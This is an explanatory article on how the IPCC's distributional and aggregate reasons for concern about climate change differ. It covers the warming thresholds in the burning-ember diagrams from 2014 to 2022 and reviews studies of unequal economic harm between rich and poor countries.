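# When do climate impacts become dangerous? Unequal harms, global totals and the lesson for AI risk assessment

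## What do the two reasons for concern count?

Since 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has summarised the risks of global warming under five categories called reasons for concern. Two of the five largely overlap. The distributional reason (RFC3) concerns risks that fall disproportionately on particular regions or groups. The aggregate reason (RFC4) concerns impacts that analysts can add up across the world in one measure, such as money, lives or species. The IPCC assesses the two separately and places serious risk at different levels of warming for each.

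The categories grew out of a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" ("anthropogenic" means caused by people). This must happen within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production from being threatened, and allows economic development to continue sustainably. The article gives no temperature and does not specify to whom the interference has to be dangerous.

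That omission matters even for the condition about food. *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern* (Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 2001), a chapter of the IPCC's third assessment report, reviewed studies of farming in a world with twice the carbon dioxide. The projected effects on world agriculture as a whole ranged from slightly negative to moderately positive. But yields tended to rise at high latitudes and fall at low ones, and some studies projected 80 to 90 million more hungry people later in the century. On these figures, tens of millions of people would lose secure access to food even though the world's harvest was safe. The word "threatened" in Article 2 could refer either to the total harvest or to the food of those people.

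### Danger as a value judgment

Smith and colleagues, whose task was to set out what research could contribute to Article 2, wrote that they "cannot answer" the question of what is dangerous. They argued that danger depends on how bad the effects are and on how unacceptable they are. Researchers can estimate how bad an effect is, but whether anyone ought to accept it is a value judgment. The chapter includes Male, the capital of the Maldives, among the places at risk. Without planned adaptation, a sea-level rise of 90 cm could put 85% of it under water. Oceanographers can improve that estimate, but their research can't settle whether the rest of the world may let the flooding happen.

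So the authors took their reasons for concern from existing debates about climate risk, declined to rank them, and left readers to decide what counts as dangerous. The IPCC has kept to that position. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* (O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, 2022), the corresponding chapter of the sixth assessment report, noted that climate impacts will in practice become dangerous at many different temperatures, depending on who or what is at risk, the circumstances, and the geographic scale and time scale considered.

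The five reasons, in the 2022 numbering, are these:

- RFC1, unique and threatened systems, covers damage to natural and human systems that have narrow geographic ranges and distinctive properties, such as coral reefs, mountain glaciers, and the Arctic and its Indigenous people.
- RFC2, extreme weather events, covers harm to health, livelihoods, assets and ecosystems from heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfire and coastal flooding.
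- RFC3, the distribution of impacts, covers risks that fall disproportionately on particular groups.
- RFC4, global aggregate impacts, covers harm that analysts can total worldwide in a single metric.
- RFC5, large-scale singular events, covers abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

The reasons for concern overlap. Smith and colleagues put small island states and indigenous communities under unique and threatened systems, although people losing their atoll to rising seas are also a clear case of unequal harm. The distributional reason therefore leaves out some of the harm to identifiable populations.

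### The distributional reason

In the 2001 chapter, the distributional reason starts from the observation that climate change will affect people differently. Some regions, countries, islands and cultures may be harmed while others benefit, at least up to a point, and the same is true of groups within a country. *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks* (2017), a review of the whole framework by O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, described this reason as covering impacts that disproportionately affect particular groups because hazards, exposure or vulnerability are uneven. The groups may differ by location, income, wealth, gender, age or another characteristic.

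The IPCC bases its judgments about risk on the three terms in that definition. A hazard is a physical event or trend related to climate, such as a storm or a rising sea. Exposure is the presence of people, ecosystems or assets in places where a hazard could harm them. Vulnerability is their susceptibility to that harm. Risk is the potential for bad consequences when the three combine, and impacts are the consequences that actually occur.

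Any of them can make risk unequal. According to the 2001 chapter, farming produces 2–3% of national income in the rich countries of the OECD and 5–58% in African countries, so African economies are more exposed if growing conditions worsen. Residents of inner cities in the United States, where more people have low incomes, are more likely to die from heat than other Americans. Where water becomes scarcer, women are likely to bear the extra labour and the nutritional effects.

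Smith and colleagues also describe research by Adger (1999) in coastal communities of northern Vietnam, where a move to market-based agriculture had reduced poor people's access to social safety nets. The same move had made it easier for rich households to overexploit the mangroves that used to shield the coast from storms. The risk to the poor in such a place could rise even if the storms stayed the same.

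"Distribution" can mean three things here: how unevenly an impact falls, how it changes inequality between people, and how severely it harms those already badly off. An assessor who measures only one of these can easily miss the others. Suppose one person earns $50,000 a year and another earns $2,000. If a storm costs the richer person $5,000 and the poorer one nothing, the loss falls entirely on one person, yet the gap between them narrows and nobody who was badly off is harmed. If a mild winter saves the richer person $1,000 in heating and does nothing for the other, inequality grows although neither has lost anything. If a drought takes a fifth of both incomes, the loss is proportionally equal and the ratio between the incomes stays at 25 to 1, but the poorer person now has only $1,600 to live on.

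The IPCC uses the distributional reason for concern mostly to track severe harm to people who are already badly off. Its 2022 chapter describes this reason as being about particularly vulnerable societies, including disadvantaged people and communities "in countries at all levels of development". Much of the evidence it cites concerns hunger, stunted growth, child mortality, water shortage and deaths from heat, with the risk generally greater in low-latitude and less developed areas. The test for high risk is whether impacts are severe and widespread, and it includes no measure of how unequal outcomes are, such as a coefficient of income inequality. A large gain for one rich northern country, with no loss anywhere else, would therefore make the effects of warming more uneven without giving the assessors any grounds to raise the risk level.

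The fit is loose, though. Some of the evidence concerns inequality in the strict sense. Smith and colleagues, for example, had medium confidence that climate change would widen income gaps between and within countries. But other evidence shows only that harms differ by region. The IPCC's fifth assessment report (2014) judged that distributional risk was already rising above the lowest level, mainly because researchers had detected falling wheat yields in Europe and South Asia and attributed them to climate change. European wheat growers are not among the world's worst off. The regional evidence in the 2022 chapter likewise includes risks to tourism, mining and construction in North America.

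A larger gap exists between the people the definition covers and those the data can show. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 chapter that their assessment rests largely on differences between nations and regions. It rests much less on differences within countries or on explicit study of vulnerable people, because the available research is too coarse. The distributional reason, as defined, covers a poor pensioner in an overheated flat in a wealthy city, but a national average doesn't show the harm to her.

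The 2017 review also notes that, outside food and water, few studies connect unequal effects to particular levels of warming. The studies on food and water mostly measure crop yields or water supply. There is much less evidence on whether people could still afford to eat.

### The aggregate reason

Smith and colleagues introduced the aggregate reason for concern as the worldwide "economic and ecological implications" of climate change. The ecological part is easy to overlook because the best-known global totals are sums of money. The 2022 definition lists monetary damage, lives affected, species lost and the degradation of ecosystems at a global scale as examples of a single metric.

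In practice, judgments about aggregate risk have often relied more on harm to species than on economic damage. The fifth assessment used both to set the moderate level of risk. Its ecological evidence was a global study of 16,857 species of birds, amphibians and corals, which estimated that about 2°C of warming would put 24–50% of the birds, 22–44% of the amphibians and 15–32% of the corals at increased risk of extinction. Central estimates of economic damage ranged from 0 to 3% of world output for warming between 1.9 and 3.0°C. For the high level, the assessment relied on the loss of biodiversity and of the services that ecosystems provide, because there were too few economic studies above 3°C to support a judgment, as O'Neill and colleagues explain in the 2017 review. The aggregate reason therefore covers more than lost GDP, or even total harm to human beings.

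Each study behind the aggregate reason may use one metric, but the studies do not all use the same one, and nobody has supplied an exchange rate between a species and a trillion dollars. The assessors weigh the composite by judgment. This matters because the choice of metric can reverse the answer. Smith and colleagues compared the populations of regions likely to lose with those of regions likely to gain, and found that warming of 1–2°C might already harm a majority of people, possibly even if the net effect in money were positive. Rich economies, many of which might benefit at first, account for most of the world's production and a smaller share of its population. The authors called these calculations back-of-the-envelope work, and they did not count winners and losers within countries. Still, the logic does not depend on the exact numbers: a count of people and a count of dollars are different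 totals. (The weights that an analyst gives to rich and poor people's losses can shift the monetary total again.)

A total puts impacts in different sectors and regions on one consistent scale, and lets governments compare climate damage with other environmental problems and with the cost of cutting emissions. Distributional studies were much less useful for such comparisons in 2001, because they could usually show the direction of a regional difference but not its size. But in a total, gains in one place cancel losses in another. The IPCC conceded in the executive summary to the 2001 chapter that aggregate analysis by its nature "masks potentially serious equity differences", and named this cancelling as one reason why such estimates are controversial.

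The two reasons for concern can cover the same harms, but the aggregate reason is about their total and the distributional reason is about who suffers them. Analysts compute global totals from regional data, often the same data they use to study distribution. The 2022 chapter includes under both headings a projection that climate change could put between 8 and 80 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050. It gives the worldwide figure under aggregate impacts, and adds under distribution that nearly 80% of these people live in Africa and Asia.

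### How to read a burning ember

IPCC authors present their judgments in a diagram known as the burning embers. In the 2022 version, each reason for concern has a vertical bar, and height on the bar shows global warming above the 1850–1900 average. Colour shows the level of risk, running from white at the bottom through yellow and red to purple. Readers can compare the risks at a given temperature by looking across the bars. Where one colour shades into the next, the risk is in transition between levels, and the IPCC gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a median estimate for that range. A dashed line at 1.09°C, the average warming of 2011–2020, separates observed impacts from projected ones.

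The original 2001 diagram had horizontal bars and only three shades, from white to dark grey. It showed warming relative to 1990, so its temperatures can't be compared directly with those in the later version.

O’Neill and colleagues use four levels of risk in the 2022 chapter, with a rule for each:

| Level | Colour | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | Scientists can detect no associated impacts and attribute them to climate change. |
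| Moderate | Yellow | Scientists can both detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence, and the assessors also take account of the other criteria for key risks. |
| High | Red | Impacts are severe and widespread, and rate high on at least one criterion for key risks. |
| Very high | Purple | The risk of severe impacts is very high, significant irreversibility or persistent hazards are present, and the ability to adapt is limited. |

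Detection means showing that something has changed, and attribution means showing that climate change helped to cause it. The criteria for key risks are the size of the harm, its likelihood, its timing and persistence, and how far people or ecosystems can respond. The rule for very high risk was slightly different in the fifth assessment. It required risk to be high on all the criteria, with limited ability to adapt as the most important. The top level has therefore always marked the point at which coping begins to fail, rather than simply more damage.

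Unlike the other transitions, entry to the moderate level depends on what scientists have established as well as on what has happened. A harm that nobody monitors stays white, so white does not mean safe. Monitoring has been uneven. Smith and colleagues noted in 2001 that studies of observed impacts clustered in North America and Europe, and they called for more in developing countries. This is a particular problem for the distributional reason, because the populations it is meant to highlight may be the last for whom researchers can meet the test of detection and attribution.

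The positions of the colours come from expert judgment. For the 2022 chapter, a group of the report's authors estimated, in two rounds, the warming at which risk passes from one level to the next. Each participant first gave an independent, anonymous estimate, and the group then discussed the estimates until it reached consensus. Authors who had not taken part reviewed the results and changed none of the transition values. This procedure makes the judgments more orderly and easier to trace, but they are still judgments, on a scale that the 2017 review calls "inherently nonlinear and qualitative".

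This limits what we can learn by comparing the bars. If the distributional bar turns red at a lower temperature than the aggregate bar, the assessors think that severe and widespread unequal harm begins at less warming than severe and widespread harm to the world total. They do not claim that the amount of harm is equal at the two points, and the diagram has no unit for comparing the amounts. O'Neill and colleagues say the bars indicate sensitivity, meaning how strongly each kind of risk responds to rising temperature.

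Temperature is also the only variable on the axis. The 2022 judgments assume little or no adaptation, meaning that people make only scattered local adjustments to what they already do, and the embers do not distinguish between more and less vulnerable societies. For some risks, these omitted factors matter more than temperature. In the hunger projections that O'Neill and colleagues assembled for the 2017 review, the total number of people at risk depended far more on how societies developed than on how much the climate warmed. The embers show the additional risk from climate change, which is the right quantity for a climate treaty but is not enough to tell a reader how badly off people will be.

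### Why the five stay separate

Smith and colleagues described each reason for concern as consistent with a "paradigm" that readers could use alone or with others to decide what level of climate change is dangerous. A government that regards the loss of any island nation as intolerable could set its limit based on unique and threatened systems alone. Another might look only at the world total and accept some warming if the benefits outweighed the harms. A third could require acceptable risk under all five. The word "paradigm" suggests that each category goes with a different idea of what makes a change in the climate bad, in addition to organizing the evidence.

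The chapter concludes that it does not appear possible, "or perhaps even appropriate", to combine the five reasons for concern into a single one that is meaningful and credible. The IPCC's executive summary keeps only the claim about possibility. This omission matters because the two claims would need different answers.

Smith and colleagues' case that the reasons for concern could not be merged was largely practical. Economic models in 2001 left out damage to unique and threatened systems, such damage was hard to add up, and research on large abrupt events had barely begun. They wrote that a combined framework was not feasible "yet", and better models could in principle remove some of these obstacles. They spent less time on why merging might be inappropriate, but a likely reason follows from their account of danger. Even with better data to inform the choice, anyone merging the reasons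 would have to decide how much economic gain makes up for a lost culture, or how many comfortable people's small benefits outweigh one community's ruin.

A treaty ends up with one temperature limit, so somebody must still merge the reasons for concern. The authors accepted this and wrote that policymakers would have to do "their own integration" of the evidence. They also reported a proposal by Schneider and colleagues (2000) to keep separate measures for market losses, deaths, ecosystems, quality of life and equity. Its proponents recognised that someone must still compare the measures, and saw that as the job of policymakers.

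The 2017 review makes the disagreement more explicit. Some people value the existence of species for its own sake, others give priority to aggregate damage, and others consider equity most important. The people who wrote the assessments differ in the same way.

Smith and colleagues refused to trade one reason for concern against another, but anyone who computes a global total has already traded one person's loss against another's gain. They acknowledged in their discussion of aggregate impacts that even when analysts can express everything in a common metric, adding it up "is not possible without value judgments".

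## At what warming does each reason place serious risk?

In the 2022 assessment, O'Neill and colleagues put the change from moderate to high risk at about 1.8°C of warming for the distributional reason and about 2.0°C for the aggregate reason. In 2014 the two points were roughly 1.5°C apart. The distributional reason still reaches high risk first, but the difference is now smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

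The reports measure warming from different baselines, so their figures must be converted to compare them. The 2001 diagram counts from 1990, when the world was already about 0.6°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, so 2°C on that diagram means about 2.6°C above the late-nineteenth-century level. The 2014 assessment counts from the 1986–2005 average, which also means adding 0.6°C. O'Neill and colleagues explain in the 2017 review that the 2014 assessment used round numbers. A threshold of 3°C became 3.6°C only in the conversion, so the decimal suggests more precision than the judgment had.

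Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, gathered all of the IPCC's ember diagrams into one database. They found that the IPCC has released the numbers behind its embers only since 2018. To get values for 2001 and for the update that Smith and colleagues published in 2009, researchers have to measure the colours on the printed figures, which adds an error of about 0.1°C. The 2009 diagram appeared in a separate paper because the IPCC's fourth assessment had revised the reasons for concern in words only. The middle shade on the early three-step scale also doesn't match any one level on the four-step scale that replaced it, so a like-for-like comparison can start only in 2014.

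The temperatures below are in °C above 1850–1900, with medians in brackets where the assessors gave them.

| Assessment | Reason | Becomes moderate | Becomes high | Becomes very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Distributional | At recent temperatures (then 0.5–0.8) | 1.6–2.6 | About 4.6 |
| 2014 | Aggregate | Between recent temperatures and 1.6 | About 3.6 | Not assessed |
| 2018 | Distributional | 0.5–0.8 | 1.5–2.0 | Not assessed |
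| 2018 | Aggregate | Complete by 1.5 | 1.5–2.5 | Not assessed |
| 2022 | Distributional | 0.7–1.0 (0.8) | 1.5–2.0 (1.8) | 2.0–3.5 (3.0) |
| 2022 | Aggregate | 1.0–1.5 (1.3) | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) | 2.5–4.5 (2.7–3.7) |

Two of the 2014 entries follow the 2017 review, but the IPCC's 2022 chapter describes them differently. The chapter says that aggregate risk in the 2014 assessment was still rising from undetectable to moderate between 1.6 and 2.6°C, and that nobody had assessed when distributional risk becomes very high. The 2017 review is probably the better guide, because Michael Oppenheimer, first author of the 2014 chapter on these risks, helped lead it, and its diagram reproduces the 2014 levels. The two accounts agree on the warming at which each reason reaches high risk.

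### The evidence in 2014

Falling wheat yields put distributional risk at the moderate level. Researchers had also detected yield gains, for example in northern Europe and South America, but under the distributional reason these did not offset the losses elsewhere. The 2014 authors took the falling yields as an early warning about food security and did not claim that they were already causing hunger.

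For high risk, O'Neill and colleagues relied on projections for crops and water. One study projected that maize yields in Africa would fall by about 21%, and rice yields in South Asia by about 4%, by the 2030s with roughly 1.6°C of warming. Another projected that in Colombia, at around 2°C, 80% of crops would suffer across 60% of the land where farmers now grow them. A third study defined a severe water loss as one exceeding 20% of the supply, or one standard deviation of the natural variation. It estimated that such losses would affect about 8% of the world's population at 1.7°C and 14% at 2.7°C, with the countries around the Mediterranean most consistently affected.

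The 8% figure helps explain why the two reasons diverged. It is a small share of the global total but amounts to more than half a billion people, concentrated in places that are already dry.

The judgment that risk becomes very high at around 4.6°C depended on the limits of adaptation. Farmers can switch to other varieties or change their planting dates, but in the tropics these measures fall short once local warming passes 3°C. The review acknowledges that this judgment left out other ways of coping, such as trade, changes in diet, less food waste and moving cropland. Including them might have raised the threshold.

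The evidence on aggregate risk was mixed. The biological studies were fairly alarming. Besides the assessment of birds, amphibians and corals described earlier, the authors used a study of 48,786 widespread plant and animal species. At 2°C of warming, about 23% of the plants and 13% of the animals would lose more than half of the area with a climate that suits them. At 3.6°C, the figures rose to 57% and 34%. Because these species are common, their disappearance from much of their range would also affect pollination, food supply and other services people rely on.

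The economic studies found much less harm, at least at low levels of warming. One estimated that 1°C would raise world output by about 2%, because extra carbon dioxide helps crops and trees grow and milder winters reduce deaths from cold and spending on heating. The same study found that the costs fell disproportionately on poorer regions, especially in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia, which its global figure doesn't show. Another study, based on people's self-reported happiness, found a loss equivalent to 0.4% of output.

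The 2014 report had to combine these two bodies of evidence. On biodiversity alone, the supplement to the 2017 review puts the start of high aggregate risk at 3.0°C. The risk to the economy did not reach the high level at any warming the studies covered, so the 2014 report set the combined threshold at 3.6°C. This step is awkward because there are few economic studies above 3°C. The lack of evidence of high economic risk seems to have counted as evidence that the risk was lower.

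The combination therefore accounts for 0.6°C of the gap between the two reasons in 2014. The whole gap was 1.5°C, measured from the midpoint of the distributional range, 2.1°C.

### Why the gap narrowed

Between 2014 and 2022, the warming at which risk becomes high fell by about 0.3°C for the distributional reason and 1.6°C for the aggregate reason. Most of the fall came with the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. According to the IPCC, the special report drew on new empirical studies of economic damage and on research into possible economic thresholds. It also used new projections of extinction, the loss of species' ranges and the transformation of whole ecosystems. Insects received particular attention because so many other species depend on them.

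The special report's embers stopped at 2.5°C, which is also the top of its aggregate range, so the cutoff might have produced the result. The 2022 group used a longer scale and still arrived at 1.5–2.5°C, although its members presumably knew the earlier answer.

Revised temperature records explain very little of the change. Marbaix and colleagues report that updating the 2014 values to use the newer estimate of past warming would raise them by only 0.08°C, whereas several thresholds moved by roughly 1°C between the two assessments. Formal expert elicitation can't explain the narrowing either, because the IPCC began using it to assess the reasons for concern only after the 2018 report.

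According to O'Neill and colleagues, seven experts judged the distributional reason in 2022 and five judged the aggregate reason. Only Rachel Warren was in both groups. The groups' medians differ by 0.2°C, which is weak evidence that one kind of risk becomes serious before the other, because both groups were small and had medium confidence in their answers.

A change in how assessors weigh the evidence may explain part of the narrowing. The economic studies in 2022 still disagreed widely. The IPCC found that if people adapted very little, losses to world output would become severe at about 4.4°C, meaning persistent annual losses on the scale of the worst recessions in history. If the 2022 group had given this measure the weight that economic evidence had in 2014, the aggregate reason would probably have reached high risk well above 2°C.

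The group relied instead on a broader set of harms. Most estimates of the effect on world output were already negative at 1.5°C, whatever the method. One study estimated that effective labour would fall by 10% at 2°C. Beyond 1.5°C, about 200 million people who depend on small-scale fishing would face severe risk, and between 330 and 396 million people could be exposed to lower crop yields. At 2°C, insects would lose much of their suitable range.

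Several of these totals count people with insecure livelihoods in poor countries, who are also the main subject of the distributional reason. Both groups cited Byers and colleagues (2018), who estimated how many people would face risks in several sectors at once, such as water, energy and food. The aggregate group cited the finding that this number roughly doubles worldwide between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and the distributional group cited the study because Asian and African regions account for 85–95% of the exposure. The more the aggregate reason relies on counts of vulnerable people, the closer its thresholds should come to those of the distributional reason. Some of the convergence since 2014 may therefore have occurred because the two reasons have become less distinct, rather than because separate lines of evidence now agree.

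New evidence also strengthened the case for high distributional risk at 1.5–2.0°C. One study estimated that the chance of maize failing in several major growing regions at once would rise from 6% to 40% at 1.5°C. Another projected that the best land for maize in East Asia would shrink by 38% at 1.5–2.0°C. The assessors had high confidence in the lower end of the range and only medium confidence in the upper end because the simulations leave out natural swings in the climate, so high risk could arrive sooner than simulated.

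The threshold for very high distributional risk fell further, from about 4.6°C to a median of 3.0°C. Much of the evidence again concerned the limits of adaptation. Changes in farm management would cut yield losses by an average of 8% by mid-century and 11% by the end of the century, too little to offset the damage in regions that are already hot. More adaptation could reduce the number of additional people at risk of hunger at 2°C from 40 million to 30 million, but the remaining damage grows above 2°C. In drying areas, each additional degree of warming would lengthen droughts by about two months below 1.5°C and by more than four months near 3°C.

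For the aggregate reason, very high risk begins at 2.5°C because of the growing loss of species worldwide. A study of 115,000 common species projected that at 3.2°C of warming, 49% of insects and 44% of plants would lose more than half their range. The economic evidence for this level mostly concerns higher temperatures. For instance, one model projected $31 trillion a year in damage from rising seas in 2100 with 4°C of warming. The group had medium confidence in the full range of 2.5–4.5°C but low confidence in its narrower estimate of 2.7–3.7°C. Since that estimate extends below the median of 3.0°C for the distributional reason, it's unclear from the assessment which reason reaches very high risk first.

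### How much of the gap comes from the rule of evidence?

Risk counts as moderate only when impacts have been detected and attributed to climate change. The distributional reason can meet this rule more easily than the aggregate reason, because a loss of wheat in one region can be enough, while the aggregate reason requires evidence of harm on a global scale.

In 2014 no measure of aggregate harm met that test. The 2017 review explains that species usually take decades to die out and that climate change is seldom the only cause. A few studies had linked warming to slower economic growth in developing countries, but none had attributed a loss in the world economy to it. Scientists had already attributed to climate change both changes in global crop yields and widespread shifts in where species live and when they breed or flower. The aggregate reason stayed at the lowest level partly because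 O'Neill and colleagues classed these as biophysical changes and species impacts, separate from aggregate harm to societies and ecosystems.

The total harm was not necessarily smaller than the regional harm. The world's gross losses include any wheat that climate change has destroyed in South Asia. A global total can show no harm only if gains elsewhere cancel that loss, or if the assessors count only losses large enough to matter worldwide. Both conditions involve values as well as evidence. Someone who thinks that a bigger harvest in northern Europe cannot make up for a failed one in South Asia would add up only the losses, and could report a worldwide harm as soon as scientists had attributed the first regional harm to climate change.

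The 2022 group applied the rule more flexibly. It set the start of moderate aggregate risk at 1.0°C mainly because of observed damage to biodiversity, including the effects of drought, bark beetle outbreaks and the decline of coral reefs. The IPCC acknowledges that there was not yet strong evidence of attributable losses of life and livelihoods globally, but the experts treated regional evidence of such losses as relevant to where the transition starts. Part of the fall in the threshold since 2014 therefore reflects a decision about what can count as evidence of a global impact.

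Comparing the risk levels gives a rough estimate of how much the rule matters. In 2022 the medians for the two reasons are 0.5°C apart at the moderate level, where the rule applies, and 0.2°C apart at the high level, where it does not. If the difference in substance between the reasons were the same at both levels, the rule would account for about 0.3°C of the gap at the moderate level, or more than half. But there is no particular reason to expect it to be the same, and the estimates are too coarse to support more than a tentative conclusion.

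In 2014 the widest gap was at the high level, so the attribution rule can't explain it. Combining the species evidence with the economic evidence produced 0.6°C of that gap. The remaining 0.9°C separates crop and water losses in vulnerable regions from the worldwide loss of species. Because these are different harms, the gap between them doesn't show what would happen if two people disagreed about how much the same harms mattered. To measure the effect of values alone, an analyst would have to keep the harms fixed and change only the weight given to each person's loss.

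The way assessors count risks can also produce a gap. Marbaix and colleagues compared embers from the regional chapters with global ones, using 121 embers for particular regions and systems and leaving out the reasons for concern. They scored each risk level from 0 to 3 and found the median at each temperature. The median regional risk rose from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2.0°C, and the median global risk between 1.5 and 2.3°C. These ranges are close to those for the distributional and aggregate reasons, although they warn that some of the match may be due to chance.

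They suggest that the two groups differ partly because a risk that is high in several regions counts several times in the regional group but only once in the global group. A global assessment may also rate a risk as lower if some regions escape it. Both effects can occur even if nobody cares more about the poor than about the world as a whole. But the comparison has a serious weakness for judging unequal harm, because the IPCC's regional chapters on Asia and on Central and South America contained no embers.

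The attribution rule also has an odd effect on the distributional reason. The range for moderate risk rose from 0.5–0.8°C in the earlier assessments to 0.7–1.0°C in 2022, even though the evidence of harm had grown stronger. The IPCC attributes the rise partly to a new estimate of past warming and partly to scientists having since observed impacts at higher temperatures. The threshold therefore depends on how warm the world was when researchers observed the impacts as well as when people began to suffer.

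### Adaptation and the seventh assessment

All of the 2022 thresholds assume little or no adaptation. Assuming more adaptation would raise the thresholds, but might not raise both by the same amount.

Marbaix and colleagues compared embers with and without high adaptation. For human systems and the services people get from ecosystems, high adaptation raised the start of the typical transition to high risk by about 0.5°C and its end by about 1°C. None of the embers for ecosystems themselves included high adaptation, partly because researchers know little about how well people can help other species cope. The distributional reason is based mostly on food, water and health, while the aggregate reason is based heavily on biodiversity. If people adapted that well, the distributional threshold could rise above the aggregate one. Poor countries would have to adapt successfully too, and the IPCC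 notes that adaptation costs them more relative to their income, for example when they build sea dikes.

For the IPCC's seventh assessment, now in preparation, Marbaix and colleagues propose that authors consider different levels of adaptation systematically and define them more consistently across chapters. They also want embers for every region, and they want experts to explain each transition in writing when they make the judgment. They propose keeping the same definitions for previously assessed risks where possible, so that readers can tell a change in the evidence from a change in method. These proposals do not bind the IPCC. The regional embers would matter most for the distributional reason, since the continents without them include some of the populations most exposed to hunger and heat.

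### Two choices the IPCC leaves open

To derive a dangerous level of warming from these thresholds, a government has to choose a reason for concern and a level of risk, since the IPCC chooses neither. If it regarded high risk as dangerous, its limit on the 2022 medians would be 1.8°C judged by distribution and 2.0°C judged by the total. If it regarded even moderate risk as dangerous, the limits would fall to 0.8°C and 1.3°C. Warming averaged about 1.2°C over the decade 2014–2023, which is above the first of these lower limits and close to the second. If it regarded only very high risk as dangerous, its limit would be about 3°C under either reason.

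On these figures, moving up one level of risk raises the warming threshold by 0.7 to 1.2°C, taking 3.2°C as the middle of the aggregate estimate for very high risk. Switching between distributional and aggregate impacts changes the threshold by at most 0.5°C. In 2014, the same switch changed the threshold for high risk by about 1.5°C, roughly as much as moving from moderate to high distributional risk. Anyone who still argues from the 2014 diagram will overstate how much the choice between distribution and the total now matters.

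A government also has to decide how much of the transition to high risk it will accept. The transition begins at 1.5°C for both reasons, so a cautious government would set the same limit under either. A government willing to accept the full transition would set its limit at 2.0°C under the distributional reason and 2.5°C under the aggregate reason.

The distributional reason has a single set of thresholds for the whole world, which hides large regional differences. The regional chapters behind it place high risk to crops at about 1.5–2°C in Africa and about 2.8°C in Europe. Very high risk begins above about 2.5°C in Africa and somewhere below 4°C in Europe. Different teams made these judgments, so the comparison is approximate, but the African and European thresholds differ by around 1°C, several times the gap between the distributional and aggregate reasons. The differences do not simply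 follow wealth, since high risk to agriculture in North America begins at about 1.5°C.

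## How unequal are the harms?

Studies of income and of deaths mostly agree that warming does more harm in hot, poor countries than in cold, rich ones. They agree much less about the size of the difference or the worldwide total. In one influential study of national income, poor regions are almost certain to lose, but the main estimate gives a 29% chance that the world as a whole would gain.

### Why poor countries lose more

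Hot places are already closer to the temperatures at which heat does damage. *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) cites evidence that crop yields, working hours and output per worker all fall sharply above thresholds between 20 and 30°C. A cool country spends few hours of the year above these thresholds, so one more degree adds few damaging hours and removes some cold ones. The same degree adds many more damaging hours in a hot country.

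To get from single hours to a whole economy, the authors add up production across all the hours of the year:

Y(T̄) = Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ(T) gᵢ(T − T̄) dT

Here T̄ is the country's average temperature, fᵢ(T) is the productivity of industry i at temperature T, and gᵢ is the spread of its working hours around the average. Productivity drops suddenly at the threshold, but total output Y changes gradually because a warmer year pushes only some working hours past the threshold. If productivity falls faster above the threshold than it rises below it, total output peaks at an average temperature lower than the threshold.

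Poor economies also depend more on farming, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Burke and colleagues found that high temperatures in poor countries reduced output outside agriculture too.

A third cause is that poor households have less money to protect themselves. *Adaptation Roadmap* (Grover-Kopec, Rode and colleagues, 2026), an energy report from the Climate Impact Lab research group, uses 40 years of data from 146 countries and finds that only the richest fifth of the world's population clearly uses more electricity on hot days. It projects that by 2050 climate change will raise yearly electricity use by 0.21 gigajoules a person in today's middle-income countries but by 0.03 in low-income ones, enough to power one LED bulb for four months. It identifies 18 countries, most of them in northern sub-Saharan Africa, where large increases in heat deaths coincide with very little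 extra electricity use. About 676 million people will live in the worst-affected parts of these countries.

Niger and Saudi Arabia face similar heat, but the projected increase in electricity use per person is about nine times as large in Saudi Arabia. Heat will kill 27,000 more people a year in Niger by 2050, according to Eos' *A Changing Climate Will Lead to More AC in Wealthier Countries* (2026).

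### National income

Burke and colleagues used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 to compare each country with itself in warmer and cooler years. Comparing India with Norway would reveal little about the effect of heat, because the two differ in so many ways besides temperature. The researchers removed each country's growth trend and any shock that hit all countries at once, such as a change in world prices. Then they estimated how growth responded to the remaining ups and downs in temperature.

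Output peaked at an annual average temperature of 13°C and fell faster and faster above that. Rich and poor countries at the same temperature responded in similar ways, and the paper concluded that poor tropical countries suffer more mainly because they are hotter. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because few countries are both hot and rich and the estimate for them is much less certain. Output responded to temperature in nearly the same way in 1960–1989 and 1990–2010, so there is little sign that economies had been adapting.

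Burke and colleagues then applied their curve to a future with very high emissions, assuming economies keep responding as they have in the past. By 2100, average income in the poorest 40% of countries would be 75% lower than without climate change, while the richest 20% would gain slightly. World output would be 23% lower.

Diffenbaugh and Burke (2019), in *Global warming has increased global economic inequality*, applied the same approach to the past. They used more than 20 climate models to estimate how warm each country would have been without human influence, then worked out how its economy would have grown. They found that warming had increased population-weighted inequality between countries by about 25% over half a century. That inequality has still declined in recent decades, but they estimate it would have declined faster without warming.

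Stanford University's *Climate change has worsened global economic inequality* reports that warming made the poorest countries 17–30% poorer per person from 1961 to 2010. India's economy was 31% smaller than it would have been without warming, and Norway's was 34% larger. The effect on the United States, China and Japan was under 2%. When countries are weighted by population, India's loss counts for far more than Norway's gain, so most of the extra inequality probably comes from people becoming poorer than they would have been. The distributional reason for concern is meant to track this kind of harm.

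*Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) found a smaller gap between rich and poor. The study used economic data for regions within countries and the temperature of the hottest few days of each year. It estimated that between 1992 and 2013, heatwaves caused by human emissions cost the poorest tenth of regions 8% of output per person a year and the richest tenth 3.5%. Unlike studies of average temperature, it leaves out the gains that mild winters can bring to cold, rich countries such as Norway.

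### Does warming lower income or slow its growth?

Much of the dispute over these estimates concerns how long the damage lasts. Suppose a country's income grows by 2% a year. If hotter weather lowers income by 1% but later growth stays at 2%, the country will be 1% poorer in fifty years than it would have been. If the heat instead cuts growth to 1% a year, the country will be about 39% poorer. The two cases look almost identical after the first year, which is why it is hard to tell from the data which one is happening.

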